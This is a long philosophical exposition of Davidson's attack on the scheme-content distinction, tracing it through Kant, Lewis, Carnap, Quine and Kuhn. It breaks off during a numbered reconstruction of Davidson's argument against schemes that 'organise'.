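# Davidson's Attack on the Scheme-Content Distinction, and Whether the Mind Imposes Concepts on Experience

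## What a conceptual scheme is supposed to be

Many philosophers have held that people organise their experience, or the world, through a system of concepts called a conceptual scheme. On this view, human knowledge has two sources. One is empirical content, the raw material that experience or the world provides before anyone applies a concept to it. The other is the scheme, which gives this material form by sorting it into objects, kinds and causes. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that all human beings share a single scheme. Later writers thought schemes could vary between languages, cultures or scientific periods, and some concluded that what is true or real varies with them.

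In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can give the division between scheme and content a clear meaning. He first delivered the paper as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in December 1973. His argument is an objection both to those who believe in one scheme and to those who believe in many, since both accept the division.

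An ordinary case shows why the picture attracts people. A shelf holds a long novel bound in three volumes and two short plays bound together in a fourth. A removal firm that charges by the piece counts four things. A reader who wants to know how much there is to read counts three. Both are right, because the firm uses the concept *volume* and the reader uses the concept *work*. The question "how many?" has no answer until someone picks a concept. It is therefore natural to say that each count depends partly on what is on the shelf and partly on the concept used to count it.

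The firm and the reader, however, can explain their counts to each other in plain English, and the shelf they both count is already described as paper, print and bindings. To get a conceptual scheme in the philosophers' sense, we have to replace the two words with whole languages or sciences, and the shelf with something no one has yet described. Much of the later dispute is about whether anything intelligible remains after those replacements.

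### Three claims in one picture

Talk of conceptual schemes usually combines several claims. Scheme-content dualism is the claim that knowledge has two separable contributors, a scheme and an uninterpreted content. Imposition is the claim that the mind supplies the conceptual form of experience rather than finding it there. Conceptual relativism adds that different minds could supply forms so different that what is true or real depends on the scheme.

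Conceptual relativism needs a dualism of scheme and content. Suppose someone reports that two communities have different conceptual schemes. If each community could translate what the other says, they would seem to have one scheme in two vocabularies, so the report implies that translation fails. But failed translation alone is poor evidence of a rival scheme, because one of the communities might be making meaningless noises. The relativist therefore needs a reason to think that both communities have schemes and that these schemes compete. The usual reason is that both schemes deal with the same stream of experience or the same nature. Davidson points out that this shared thing has to lie outside every scheme and be neutral between them. It also can't simply be what the two languages are about, because a common subject matter would make translation possible again.

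Dualism does not require relativism. Kant is the standard example of someone who separated the form of knowledge from its matter and allowed only one form. Davidson grants that such philosophers exist but still counts them among his targets, remarking that "even monotheists have religion." He also suggests that anyone who sets out to describe "our conceptual scheme" assumes, if the phrase is taken literally, that there might be others. This is a weak reason to link the two doctrines, because it depends on the word "our", and Kant thought he could show that no other set of basic concepts would give human beings experience of objects. Still, separating form from matter raises the question of whether the same matter might have taken another form, and the dualist needs a further argument to say no.

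Imposition is a separate claim from dualism and relativism, because it concerns where the form comes from. A dualist could reject it and hold that people copy their concepts from divisions already present in the world. Kant accepted imposition without accepting relativism, so an argument that refutes relativism might not refute imposition. An argument against dualism is a greater threat, but it applies to imposition only if a mind that supplies form must supply it to material that exists independently, and it is disputable whether Kant thought so.

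### How one scheme became many

Kant gave language no important role in determining the scheme. In *Conceptual Schemes and Relativism*, Makeeva and Smirnov (2020) trace the shift toward language to his younger contemporaries and successors in Germany, among them Johann Gottfried Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt. They were more interested in the differences between peoples, thought that language holds a society together, and accepted that human beings order their experience in more than one way.

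The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf gave this thought its best-known modern form. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Whorf describes language as "a classification and arrangement of the stream of sensory experience" and compares what it does to what science does. He adds that observers with the same physical evidence will arrive at the same picture of the universe only if their linguistic backgrounds are similar or can somehow be "calibrated". This account contains everything the relativist needs: a language that organises, an experience that it organises, and a possible failure of translation between languages.

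The division reached English-speaking philosophers largely through C. I. Lewis, who taught at Harvard and published *Mind and the World Order* in 1929. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he divided perceptual knowledge into three elements: the immediate data of sense, which he called the given, the act of interpreting the given as an experience of a certain kind of thing, and the concept used in that interpretation. When I see a table, I am immediately aware of specific sensory qualities. When I take them as the look of a table, I also expect other experiences, such as feeling something hard if I reach out. If I had applied the concept of a horse, or of a hallucinated table, I would have expected something else.

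For Lewis, when experience disappoints my expectations, it can show that I interpreted the given wrongly, but not that the concept I used was wrong. People bring concepts to experience and keep or drop them on pragmatic grounds of usefulness and convenience. When scientists find that no figures in our space are Euclidean and stop interpreting experience with Euclid's geometry, they replace one set of concepts with another. The old principles do not become false, because they only spelled out the old concepts. Lewis thus combined dualism with the view that the mind imposes concepts on experience, and he allowed for alternative sets of concepts while holding that the given stays the same under all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies his division of experience into given content and imposed form with the doctrine that Davidson later attacked, and adds that in Lewis's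 mind it may have owed more to Kant than to the empiricists.

Rudolf Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, moved the choice from concepts to languages. He was a logical empiricist, one of a group who wanted to rebuild scientific knowledge from experience and modern logic. He says that to talk about a new kind of entity, one must first introduce a linguistic framework, a system of new ways of speaking with rules for their use. Everyday talk of observable things is one framework and talk of numbers is another. Within the framework of things, one can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and find out by looking. A philosopher who asks whether the world of things is itself real is asking a question from outside the framework, and Carnap denies that it has a true or false answer. He thinks we can only make a practical decision about whether to go on talking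 that way. We could instead restrict ourselves to a language of sense data, or build a language with some other structure.

Carnap recommends tolerance about which linguistic framework to adopt, with the choice guided by efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity. His pluralism is mild, because he does not claim that users of different frameworks must fail to understand each other, and he treats the efficiency of the thing language as a matter of fact that rests on the content of our experiences. But his position does depend on a distinction between adopting a language and asserting something in it. In a footnote, he observes that Willard Van Orman Quine recognises no sharp boundary between the two.

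### Quine's two dogmas

The reasons are in Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, where he attacks two beliefs that he thinks have shaped modern empiricism.

One is the analytic-synthetic distinction. An analytic truth is true by virtue of meanings alone, while a synthetic truth also depends on facts. "No unmarried man is married" stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" can be turned into that sentence only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, so the distinction needs an account of synonymy. Quine considers several. Dictionary definitions cannot explain synonymy, because lexicographers report synonymies that already exist. Another proposal is that two expressions are synonyms if one can replace the other everywhere without turning a truth into a falsehood. But if "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly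 the same animals, they would pass this test in a simple language despite their difference in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, because it is not necessary that whatever has a heart has a kidney. But in the sense required here, "necessarily" applies only to analytic truths, so the account relies on the notion of analyticity it was meant to explain.

The other dogma is reductionism, the belief that every meaningful statement can be rebuilt by logic from terms that refer to immediate experience. Carnap attempted such a construction in the 1920s, but Quine argues that it failed for statements that assign a quality to a point in space and time. Carnap gave rules for deciding which of these statements to accept, taking into account the simplicity of the whole system, but no way to translate them into statements about sense data. A weaker form of the dogma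 survived, which holds that each statement, taken by itself, has one range of experiences that would confirm it and another that would count against it. Quine rejects this too, because he thinks statements about the external world can be tested against experience "only as a corporate body." If experience conflicts with my belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, I can drop the belief, keep it and attribute the experience to hallucination, or in the extreme case amend a law of logic.

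Quine calls the two dogmas "at root identical". If every statement had its own share of empirical content, there could be a statement whose share was nil, which would be confirmed whatever happened and so be an analytic truth. This limiting case makes no sense if statements don't have separate shares.

Quine keeps the contrast between language and experience. He says that science "taken collectively" depends on both, and denies only that we can trace their separate contributions in single statements. He describes our beliefs as a man-made fabric that touches experience along its edges. He treats the conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. Physical objects are posits that help us do this, and their epistemic standing differs from that of Homer's gods only in degree. The division now falls between science as a whole and the experience it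 has to accommodate, instead of within each sentence.

### From two dogmas to a third

Quine's result seems to favour relativism. If no sentences are true by meaning alone, then nothing cleanly separates what a group's words mean from the theory its members believe, and a large enough change of theory looks like a change of meaning. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that this happens in the history of physics. Oprea's *On the Origins of the Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* summarises his example of the word "force". For Aristotle, a force causes motion, and a body with no force acting on it comes to rest. For Newton, a force causes acceleration, and a moving body with no force acting on it keeps moving. Physicists kept the word but gave up the principles that had fixed its meaning. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* also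 appeared in 1962, wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". Both men called such theories incommensurable, which Davidson takes to mean that neither can be translated into the other.

This seems to yield a recipe for making new schemes. On this view, when speakers of a language come to accept a wide range of important sentences that they used to reject, they have not simply changed their minds, because the sentences now mean something else. Davidson replies with a joking example in which a Minister of Scientific Language orders people to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about physiological states instead. If a citizen obeys, the minister cannot tell from the change of vocabulary alone whether the citizen has new concepts or is using the new phrases to do the job of the old ones. So far the relativist has established only that the truth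 of a sentence depends on the language it belongs to, which everyone already knew, and Kuhn's scientists may be "only words apart." Davidson's reply shows only that a change in the sentences people accept leaves open whether their concepts have changed.

If relativism still seems exciting, it must rest on something stronger, which Davidson finds by comparing two ways of talking about many worlds. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson asked readers to imagine worlds very different from ours. We can describe these in our present language by keeping the meanings of our words and changing which sentences count as true. That exercise assumes a distinction within language between what our words mean and how things happen to be. Kuhn instead asks us to imagine observers who approach a single world with different systems of concepts. The distinction here is between an entire language and something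 that no language has yet interpreted.

Giving up the analytic-synthetic distinction does not remove the larger contrast between scheme and content. Philosophers had explained analytic sentences as those that lack empirical content. Someone who follows Quine in rejecting that class of sentences may say that *all* sentences have empirical content, but still keeps the idea of empirical content and the idea of a language as a system that organises it or answers to it. Davidson calls this remaining dualism the third dogma of empiricism, and perhaps the last, since it is unclear what would be distinctive about empiricism without it.

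The name "third dogma of empiricism" fits the Quine of 1951, who calls himself an empiricist in the same sentence that calls the conceptual scheme a tool, although he later disputed Davidson's reading of it. It fits Feyerabend and Kuhn less well because, as Oprea notes, both were well-known opponents of empiricism. Oprea concludes that the real target is an idea of Kant's that philosophers of many schools had adopted. Makeeva and Smirnov go further and read both men as denying that a scheme can be cleanly separated from what it applies to. In reply, Davidson can cite Feyerabend's proposal to compare theories from a point outside them all, by appeal to human experience as "an actually existing process". His evidence against Kuhn is weaker, because the passage he quotes says only that words such as "mass" and "cell" attach to nature differently after a scientific revolution, and "nature" there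 could just mean the ordinary world that scientists study.

In the rest of his argument, Davidson examines what the relation between scheme and content could be. He concludes that neither "organising" nor "fitting" describes a relation that could make sense of a language we cannot translate. Where translation fails only in part, he concludes that nothing forces us to say that other people have different concepts rather than just different beliefs. He thinks it follows that we cannot intelligibly say either that schemes differ or that all human beings share one. Truth does not become relative as a result, because the behaviour of familiar objects makes our sentences true or false, with no scheme between us and those objects.

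## Kant: how concepts form the objects of experience

Davidson counts Kant among his targets even though Kant allowed only one scheme. Whether that is fair depends on what Kant thinks concepts do to the material of the senses, a main subject of his *Critique of Pure Reason*. The book appeared in 1781, and Kant rewrote large parts for a second edition in 1787. Scholars cite it by the page numbers of the two editions, with A for the first and B for the second.

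According to Kant, human knowledge needs two capacities. We receive representations through *sensibility* when things affect us, and we think about objects through the *understanding*, using concepts. "Representation" is his general term for anything in the mind that presents something, from a sensation to a thought. An *intuition* is a representation that refers directly to a particular object, while a concept refers to objects indirectly, through features that many things can share.

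Neither capacity yields knowledge alone. Kant writes in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A51/B75) that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." He adds that their need for each other is a strong reason to separate their contributions carefully. In a passage from the introduction that Oprea quotes, he similarly says that experience may be a compound of what we receive through impressions and what our own cognitive faculty adds, and that we need long practice to tell the addition from the raw material. Kant was therefore a dualist at least in holding that we can examine the two contributions separately.

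### Matter, form, space and time

Kant uses *appearance* for what an intuition presents before we have determined what it is. At A20/B34 he divides an appearance into matter and form. The matter is what corresponds to sensation, and the form is what allows the appearance's many elements to be ordered in relation to one another. He argues that the form in which sensations are ordered cannot itself be a sensation. The matter comes to us only through experience, so the form must already be in the mind a priori, that is, independently of experience.

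This argument is not enough on its own, because the order of two sounds might reach us along with them even though it is not a third sound. Kant has further arguments specifically about space and time. He says that we must already represent space to represent things as outside us and next to each other, so we can't have got the idea of space by comparing things we found there (A23/B38). We can think of space with no objects in it, but we can't represent there being no space (A24/B38–39). He also thinks geometry gives us necessary truths about space, which we could not have learned from observation.

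Kant concludes that space is the form in which outer things appear to human beings, and time is the form in which everything appears to us, including our own mental states. He calls space "empirically real" because everything we can meet outside us is in it, and "transcendentally ideal" because it is nothing once we disregard our way of perceiving (A28/B44). He says we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions (A27/B43).

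For Kant, space and time are not concepts. A concept such as *tree* has many separate instances, whereas there is only one space, and all smaller spaces are parts of it (A25/B39). This complicates fitting him into the later picture of scheme and content, because the material our concepts work on already has a spatial and temporal form, and that form comes from us too. If we remove from the perception of a body what the understanding thinks in it, such as substance and force, and also sensory qualities such as hardness and colour, its extension and shape remain (A20–21/B35).

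### Synthesis and the categories

A person who looks at a house takes in a roof, a door and some windows one after another. To perceive a house, she has to go through these elements, hold on to them and put them together. Kant calls the many elements of an intuition its *manifold* and the act of putting them together *synthesis* (A77/B102–103). He assigns synthesis to the imagination and says that we are rarely conscious of it. Concepts give the synthesis unity by supplying a rule for it. For instance, when we count a large number of things in tens, the decimal system is the rule by which we combine them (A78/B104).

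Kant looks to logic for the concepts we would need to combine the elements of *any* object. A judgment also unites several representations, and he thinks logic gives a complete list of the ways it can do so. At A79/B104–105 he claims that the same function unites representations in a judgment and in an intuition. Each form of judgment therefore yields one basic concept of an object, a category.

| | Forms of judgment | Categories |
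|---|---|---|
| Quantity | universal, particular, singular | unity, plurality, totality |
| Quality | affirmative, negative, infinite | reality, negation, limitation |
| Relation | categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | substance and accident, cause and effect, interaction |
| Modality | problematic, assertoric, apodictic | possibility, existence, necessity |

Kant illustrates the step from judgment to category at B128–129. Logic allows both "All bodies are divisible" and "Something divisible is a body", so either concept can serve as the subject. But if I bring a body under the category of substance, the body must be the subject. I have to treat what I perceive as something that has properties, and never as merely a property of something else.

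Most of our concepts are empirical. We acquire a concept such as *dog* through experience and reflection on it, and we need no special argument for our right to use it, because experience can always show us things it applies to (A84–85/B116–117). The concept of cause does need such an argument. To call A the cause of B is to say that B follows from A necessarily and by a universal rule, but experience shows only what usually follows (A91/B124). David Hume had concluded that the apparent necessity is only a habit of expectation in us. Kant replies that the concept must either have its basis in the understanding or be an illusion. He says that sense impressions first prompt us to produce such concepts, so he doesn't mean that we are born with them ready-made (A86/B118).

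Kant therefore claims that the mind imposes the categories on experience, but not concepts such as *dog*. Even with the categories, the mind supplies only very general structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* distinguishes his principle that every event has some cause from the particular laws that connect one kind of event with another. We know the principle a priori, but we need experience to find out that sunlight warms things or that gravity weakens with the square of the distance (B165). Kant still holds that particular laws are necessary and not mere regularities, and that their necessity comes from their relation to the a priori principles.

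### How a concept can make an object possible

At A92/B125 Kant says that a representation and its object can necessarily agree in only two ways. Either the object makes the representation possible, as happens with sensation, or the representation makes the object possible. He says a representation can determine its object in advance "if cognizing something as an object is possible only through it," but he denies that we bring things into existence by thinking of them.

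Kant's categories are roughly comparable to the rules of chess. The rules do not create the wood, but without them nothing would be a bishop or a checkmate. Similarly, the category of cause does not produce the events we perceive, but Kant thinks that without it we could not recognise anything as an event in a world of objects. The comparison is imperfect because we can describe the pieces of wood without mentioning chess, but on Kant's view we can't know anything as an object without the categories.

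Kant contrasts human beings with a divine understanding that would create its objects by thinking of them. Such an understanding would not need the categories, because they are rules for combining material that comes from elsewhere (B145). So when Kant says that concepts make the objects of experience possible, he means possible *as objects that we can know*. The existence of these objects and our sensations of them do not come from our concepts.

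### The Transcendental Deduction

Kant still has to show that the categories really do apply to everything we experience. He calls this argument the Transcendental Deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009), he took the word "deduction" from German law, where it meant an argument that justified a claim to property. He starts from *apperception*, a person's awareness of representations as her own. In the second edition, Kant argues roughly as follows:

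1. I must be able to attach the thought "I think" to a representation if it is to be anything to me (B131–132).
2. I can represent myself as the same subject of many representations only if I combine them and am conscious of their combination (B133).
3. The senses never supply combination, which is always an act of the understanding (B129–130).
4. Representations refer to an object only if a concept unites them in one consciousness (B137).
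5. We unite representations in this way by judging, and judgment has a fixed set of forms (B140–143).
6. The categories are these forms of judgment, applied to the manifold of an intuition (B143).
7. So the manifold of any single intuition of mine falls under the categories (B143).
8. Everything we perceive is in space or time, and the unity of space and time depends on the same kind of combination (B160–161).
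9. So everything we can perceive falls under the categories (B161).

Critics have attacked the second step in particular. For Hume, a mind is only a collection of perceptions linked by association. Kant answers at B133 that if a separate awareness accompanied each perception, these awarenesses would be scattered, and none would show that one subject has them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by Robert Howell and James van Cleve. They think the argument requires me to be conscious of all the elements of an intuition together, since I would have no need to combine them if I could be aware of them only one at a time. But Howell doubts that we can do this for every intuition. The entry's reply is that Kant may need less, since I can at least represent myself as the same subject when I attribute different representations to myself. I never observe this subject, so I must be relying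 on some unity among the representations, and Kant can argue that synthesis explains that unity.

The third step matters more for imposition, and Kant says less in its defence. Even if I can be conscious of myself as one subject only when my representations are connected, it doesn't follow that I connected them. They might have reached me already connected, in an order that the things around me had. Kant denies this because he holds that combination is an act and that the senses only receive. Anyone who thinks that we can perceive relations as directly as we perceive colours will reject this premise. Kant therefore assumes much of the imposition claim at this point in the Deduction without proving it.

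Kant also explains why objects require judgment without showing that they require these twelve categories. By association alone, I could say only that I feel weight when I hold up a body. When I judge that the body is heavy, I connect body and weight in the object, whatever state I am in (B142). This does not show that every intuition needs a concept of cause. Kant also admits that he can give no further reason why we have just these categories or forms of judgment (B145–146). At B148 he extends the categories to any intuition that depends on the senses, whether or not it resembles ours. It is hard to see how he could rule out another thinker who depends on the senses but judges in other forms.

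Westphal, in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, defends the argument as sound and as independent of Kant's idealism. Others, as Guyer (2004) reports in *Pure concepts of the understanding*, find a convincing link between self-consciousness and the categories only when Kant turns to time and argues that we need to make judgments about objects before we can judge the order of our own experiences.

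### The categories in time: the house and the ship

Before he gives that argument, Kant has to explain how a category can apply to anything we perceive. A plate looks round, so we can see in it something that belongs to the concept of a circle (A137/B176), but nobody sees causality in this way. The category and the perception need a link that has something in common with both, and Kant finds it in time, since everything we perceive is in time. He calls this link a *schema*, a rule that the imagination follows, and his account of these rules the schematism.

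Empirical concepts have schemata too. The concept *dog* contains a rule for outlining a four-footed animal in general, which no single picture could do (A141/B180). The schema of a category is more abstract, because it specifies how something must be in time for the category to apply. For substance, the schema is that something persists while other things change. For cause, it is that one state follows another according to a rule, and for interaction, that the states of two things exist together according to a rule (A144/B183–184). The concept of cause, which Kant took from the form of an "if … then" judgment, thus becomes a concept of order in time.

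In the Second Analogy of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argues that every change has a cause. Our perceptions always come one after another, whether or not the things we perceive do. I can look at a house from the roof down or from the ground up, and nobody concludes that the roof existed before the ground floor (A190–192/B235–238). If I watch a ship moving downstream, I see it higher up the river first and lower down afterwards, and I could not have seen these positions in the opposite order (A192/B237). I have a series of perceptions in both cases, but I perceive a change only when I watch the ship.

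We cannot read the difference off the perceptions, which are successive in both cases. Nor can we compare each perception with a date, because we do not perceive time itself (B233). Kant argues that I take the order of the ship's positions to be fixed, and that I can do this only if I think of each state as following from something earlier according to a rule, which is to apply the concept of cause. The earlier situation must contain something from which the later one follows, such as the current, though I may not yet know what it is. Kant does not mean that the ship's position upstream causes its position downstream.

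P. F. Strawson, whose example of many worlds Davidson used, objected in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that the word "necessary" changes its meaning in this argument. If the ship moved downstream and I saw both positions in the same way, I had to see the upper one first. This necessity concerns the order of my perceptions. It does not follow that the ship had to move downstream, as a causal law would require. A defender can reply that Kant does not infer a cause from the fixed order of my perceptions. He says that we must derive that order from the order in the object (A193/B238), and he asks how I could think of an order in the object at all when I never perceive time itself.

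That reply improves the argument, but it leaves open whether the rule has to be causal. In *An Objection to Kant's Second Analogy*, Lambeth argues that we could use the concept of a logical condition to identify real changes, without supposing that what we perceived first causally necessitates what we perceived next. If she is right, the experience of change may require some ordering concept without requiring Kant's concept of causation.

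### Whether the mind makes nature

Readers disagree about how literally to take Kant's talk of what the mind contributes to experience. Strawson took it literally. In *The Bounds of Sense* he distinguished two projects in the *Critique*. One is an analysis of what any experience must contain for us to make sense of it. The other describes a process in which things in themselves, which are outside space and time, affect the mind, and the mind produces nature by giving form to the result. Strawson thought that Kant believed in this process and that it was incoherent, because it applies words such as "affect" beyond any experience that could give them meaning. He wanted to keep the analysis and discard the rest.

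Much in Kant supports the literal reading. At B159–160 he says that the categories let us prescribe laws to nature and even "make nature possible". At B164 he says that the laws of nature exist only relative to a subject with understanding, just as appearances exist only relative to a subject with senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an idealist interpretation on which the objects of experience *result* from mental processing that uses the categories, which is why the categories apply to them.

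The American philosopher Henry Allison defended a more modest reading in *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* (1983). He treats space, time and the categories as "epistemic conditions", which anything must meet for us to know it as an object. He distinguishes these from psychological mechanisms and from conditions on the existence of things. On this reading, appearances and things in themselves are the same objects considered in two ways, either as we can know them or in abstraction from the conditions under which we know them. Allison can point to A92/B125, where Kant ties the making of objects to knowing something *as* an object, and to A28/B44, where Kant calls space ideal with regard to things "when reason considers them in themselves".

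One of Kant's own arguments rules out a crude version of imposition. At B167–168 he imagines someone claiming that the categories are habits of thought our creator implanted in us and arranged to match the laws of nature. Kant replies that we could not then say that an effect is connected with its cause in the object, only that we are built so that we can't think otherwise, which is exactly what the sceptic wants. The necessity has to belong to the objects themselves. This fits Allison's reading easily, but it also fits Strawson's, since a mind that really produced nature would have put the necessity there. B164 is harder for Allison, because Kant speaks there of what the laws of nature *are* and not only of how we know them. The text does not settle the question, but the modest reading has the advantage that it does not make Kant's view depend on an unobservable process outside time.

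### Whether we can perceive objects without concepts

A related dispute concerns what sensibility can do by itself. Conceptualist readers, such as John McDowell, hold that an intuition can present an object only if our conceptual capacities are already at work in it. Robert Hanna, in *Kant and Nonconceptual Content* (2005), and Lucy Allais, in *Kant, Non-Conceptual Content and the Representation of Space* (2009), deny this. Allais argues that intuitions present us with particular things around us in space without the help of concepts, which we need to think about those things. Hanna appeals to Kant's example of a left and a right hand, which can match in every feature a description could mention. We still perceive the difference between them, so he concludes that perception has content that concepts do not supply.

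Hanna and Allais's best evidence comes from the pages just before the Deduction. At A90/B122 Kant says that appearances can "be given in intuition without functions of the understanding". He then imagines appearances so confused that nothing in them corresponds to the concept of cause, and says that they would still offer objects to our intuition (A90–91/B123). Conceptualists answer that he is describing a worry the Deduction is meant to remove. The passage's position supports them, although Kant states the first claim as a fact, not a supposition. Hanna and Allais can also cite B145, where Kant says, after the main argument, that we must receive the manifold before the understanding combines it and independently of its doing so. But a manifold is a set of elements to be combined, and Kant does not say there that it already presents an object.

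Conceptualists can also cite strong passages. Kant says that intuitions without concepts are blind, which naturally suggests that they show us nothing. Hanna replies that Kant is describing what knowledge requires, and that a blind intuition may still have an object even though we can't make a judgment with it. B161 is harder to explain away, because Kant says there that even perception is possible only through a synthesis subject to the categories. In a footnote on the same pages, he says that the unity of space, which he had earlier credited to sensibility, presupposes a synthesis that does not belong to the senses. But he adds that this unity precedes any concept and belongs to space and time, not to the concept of the understanding. That leaves room for an intermediate view, on which perceiving objects requires synthesis but does not require us to apply concepts.

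On Hanna's reading, we can perceive objects without the categories, and he accepts the awkward consequence that some of these objects might not conform to them. He calls these "rogue objects" and concludes that the Deduction does not prove what Kant wanted it to prove. The conceptualist reading avoids this problem but makes the manifold, the other half of Kant's division, more obscure. If even seeing a house involves the categories, nobody ever encounters the manifold uncombined, and Kant can describe it only as what would be left if we subtracted what the understanding contributes.

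## Davidson's first step: schemes as languages that organise something

Kant's manifold is hard to describe by itself, and Davidson finds a similar difficulty in later versions of the division between scheme and content. He starts with the scheme, however, and first asks how anyone could tell whether schemes differ.

Relativists often say that people look at one world from different points of view. Davidson replies that different viewpoints make sense only if we can plot them all on one map, and that a shared map would make them easier to compare than relativists allow. He also notes that the relativists' own examples are easy to follow. Whorf thought the metaphysics of Hopi too alien to match up with English, yet he explained Hopi sentences in English. Such cases fall short of the deep differences relativists have in mind, so Davidson needs a test for those differences.

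### Why he identifies schemes with languages

Davidson assumes that people with different schemes speak different languages. But people who speak different languages can share a scheme, since French and English speakers can say the same things in different words. He therefore identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so a different scheme would have to be a language we could not translate into ours.

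Davidson defends identifying conceptual schemes with languages by considering the alternatives. If the mind's categories were separate from the structure of language, we would have to ask which controls the other. Someone might say instead that all language distorts reality, and that the mind can grasp reality only without words. But a mind that grasped reality without any distortion would need to have no categories or concepts of its own, and Davidson thinks it would then lack the traits that make it a mind. He also holds that nobody can lose language and keep the power of thought, so we cannot temporarily set aside our own scheme and compare it with others from outside.

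Quine accepted the identification of conceptual schemes with languages. In a reply to Davidson, quoted in Wang's *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009), he says he could have written "language" wherever he wrote "conceptual scheme", and that by a very alien scheme he meant a language that is awkward or baffling to translate. Wang objects that Kant and many relativists never thought of schemes in this way. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) makes a related complaint, that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes.

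### Complete failure and the quick argument

For Davidson, translation fails completely when no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partially when some range can and some cannot. He sets aside the possibility that translation might work in only one direction. His argument about organising concerns complete failure.

Davidson rejects one quick argument against the possibility of complete failure of translation, although he accepts its conclusion. The argument is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. Davidson objects that this does little more than make translatability into a familiar language part of what "language" means, and a relativist has no reason to accept that as a stipulation.

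Davidson finds some support for the conclusion in the connection between speech and thought. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must represent himself as believing it, and must intend to do so. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such specific beliefs and intentions to anyone without translating his words. But Davidson admits that the case remains obscure until we know more about how speech and thought are connected. We can sometimes have good evidence that something is language before we can translate any of it. Scholars treated the Linear B tablets from Bronze Age Greece as writing for decades before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. But they expected that someone would eventually read the tablets, so this is not an example of an untranslatable language.

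Davidson's argument here depends heavily on whether there could be meaning that no observer could discover. According to the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, Davidson was convinced that we must understand meaning from the third-person point of view, because language is essentially public. Someone who doesn't share that conviction can agree that we would never identify an untranslatable language and still believe that such languages exist.

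### Saturnian and Plutonian

One attempt to describe an untranslatable language uses a chain of translations. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian. Plutonian may still be untranslatable into English, because small losses at each stage may add up to a large one. With enough stages, we seem to reach a language with concepts totally unlike ours.

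Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. She might tell us so, or at least we might take her to be telling us so. But we would then have to wonder whether we had translated her correctly, since the word we took to mean "translate" might mean something else. He concludes that the chain of translations adds nothing new to the dispute.

This answer works against anyone who offers the chain as independent evidence. It is weaker if our translation of Saturnian has worked well for years in trade, science and conversation, because we would then need a better reason to doubt one word than the wish to avoid an unwelcome result. The example also suggests a more modest requirement, that every language must be interpretable by *some* other speaker. Plutonian meets that requirement even if we can never understand it.

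The chain also raises the question of how much loss a translation may involve. Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, points out that Quine's notion of translation requires only a systematic correlation that meets some reasonable constraints, so almost any two languages of comparable richness would pass. Aune wants a stricter notion, on which the parts of the sentences also correspond, and uses an example from Whorf's work on Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island. Whorf translated one Nootka sentence as "he invites people to a feast", but analysed it into elements for boiling, a result, eating, those who do something, and going for. More literally, it means that someone goes for eaters of cooked food. Whorf thought that the smooth English version falsely split the sentence into subject and predicate. Aune concludes that such languages can embody different schemes, and that a person can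 understand both languages fully without being able to match them closely.

Davidson could grant most of this. Whorf's analysis tells an English reader what the sentence means and how its elements contribute to that meaning, so translation has not failed completely. Aune's stricter notion allows for different schemes, but only because it makes them much less mysterious.

### Organising and fitting

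To defend complete failure of translation, a relativist has to say what makes an activity a language without mentioning translation. T. R. Edward's *Why bother?* explains that this is why Davidson considers the talk of schemes "organising" things. If an activity counts as a language because it organises the world or experience, it might be a language whether or not we can translate it.

Davidson sorts the many metaphors in the literature by two questions: what a scheme does, and what it does it to.

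| | The world | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A scheme organises | Quine's talk of breaking reality down into separate objects | Whorf's arrangement of the stream of sensory experience |
| A scheme fits | a theory's being true to the facts | Quine's use of science to predict future experience |

Organising concerns the parts of language we use to pick out and classify things, such as names and predicates like "is a fish". Fitting concerns whole sentences, which can agree or conflict with the evidence. Davidson later argues that fitting comes down to truth, and that we cannot understand truth apart from translation.

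Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, raises the objection that schemes might relate to their content in some way other than organising or fitting it. Davidson does not prove that these are the only two options. Goldberg thinks he does not need to, because if Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation works, it also rules out complete failure.

### The argument against organising

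Relativists like the word "organising" because it suits cases where people apply different concepts to the same things. A researcher who studies the 2008 financial crash and one who studies the moons of Jupiter use different concepts, but nobody thinks this shows that they have rival schemes. Edward contrasts them with two people who stand in the same place and look in the same direction, where one distinguishes herself from her shadow and the other lacks the concepts to do so.

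Davidson replies that we can organise something only if it contains or consists of several things. A person who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If someone told us to organise the closet itself but not its contents, we would not know what to do. He asks how one would organise the Pacific Ocean, and suggests straightening its shores, moving its islands or destroying its fish.

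The same goes for experience. It might consist of events such as losing a button, feeling warm or hearing an oboe. Whatever we choose, we have to *individuate* the items, which means having some way to tell where one ends and another begins. Davidson says that we will do this by familiar principles, so a language that organises these items must be very like ours. Edward, in *Conceptual schemes, analytic truths, and organizing the Pacific Ocean*, reconstructs the argument in numbered premises. With Davidson's claim about pluralities made explicit, and applied to the world as well as experience, it runs roughly as follows:

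1. A language can organise something only if that thing contains or consists of several items.
2. If our language and another organise the same thing, they organise the same items.
3. If they organise the same items, both have ways to refer to those items.
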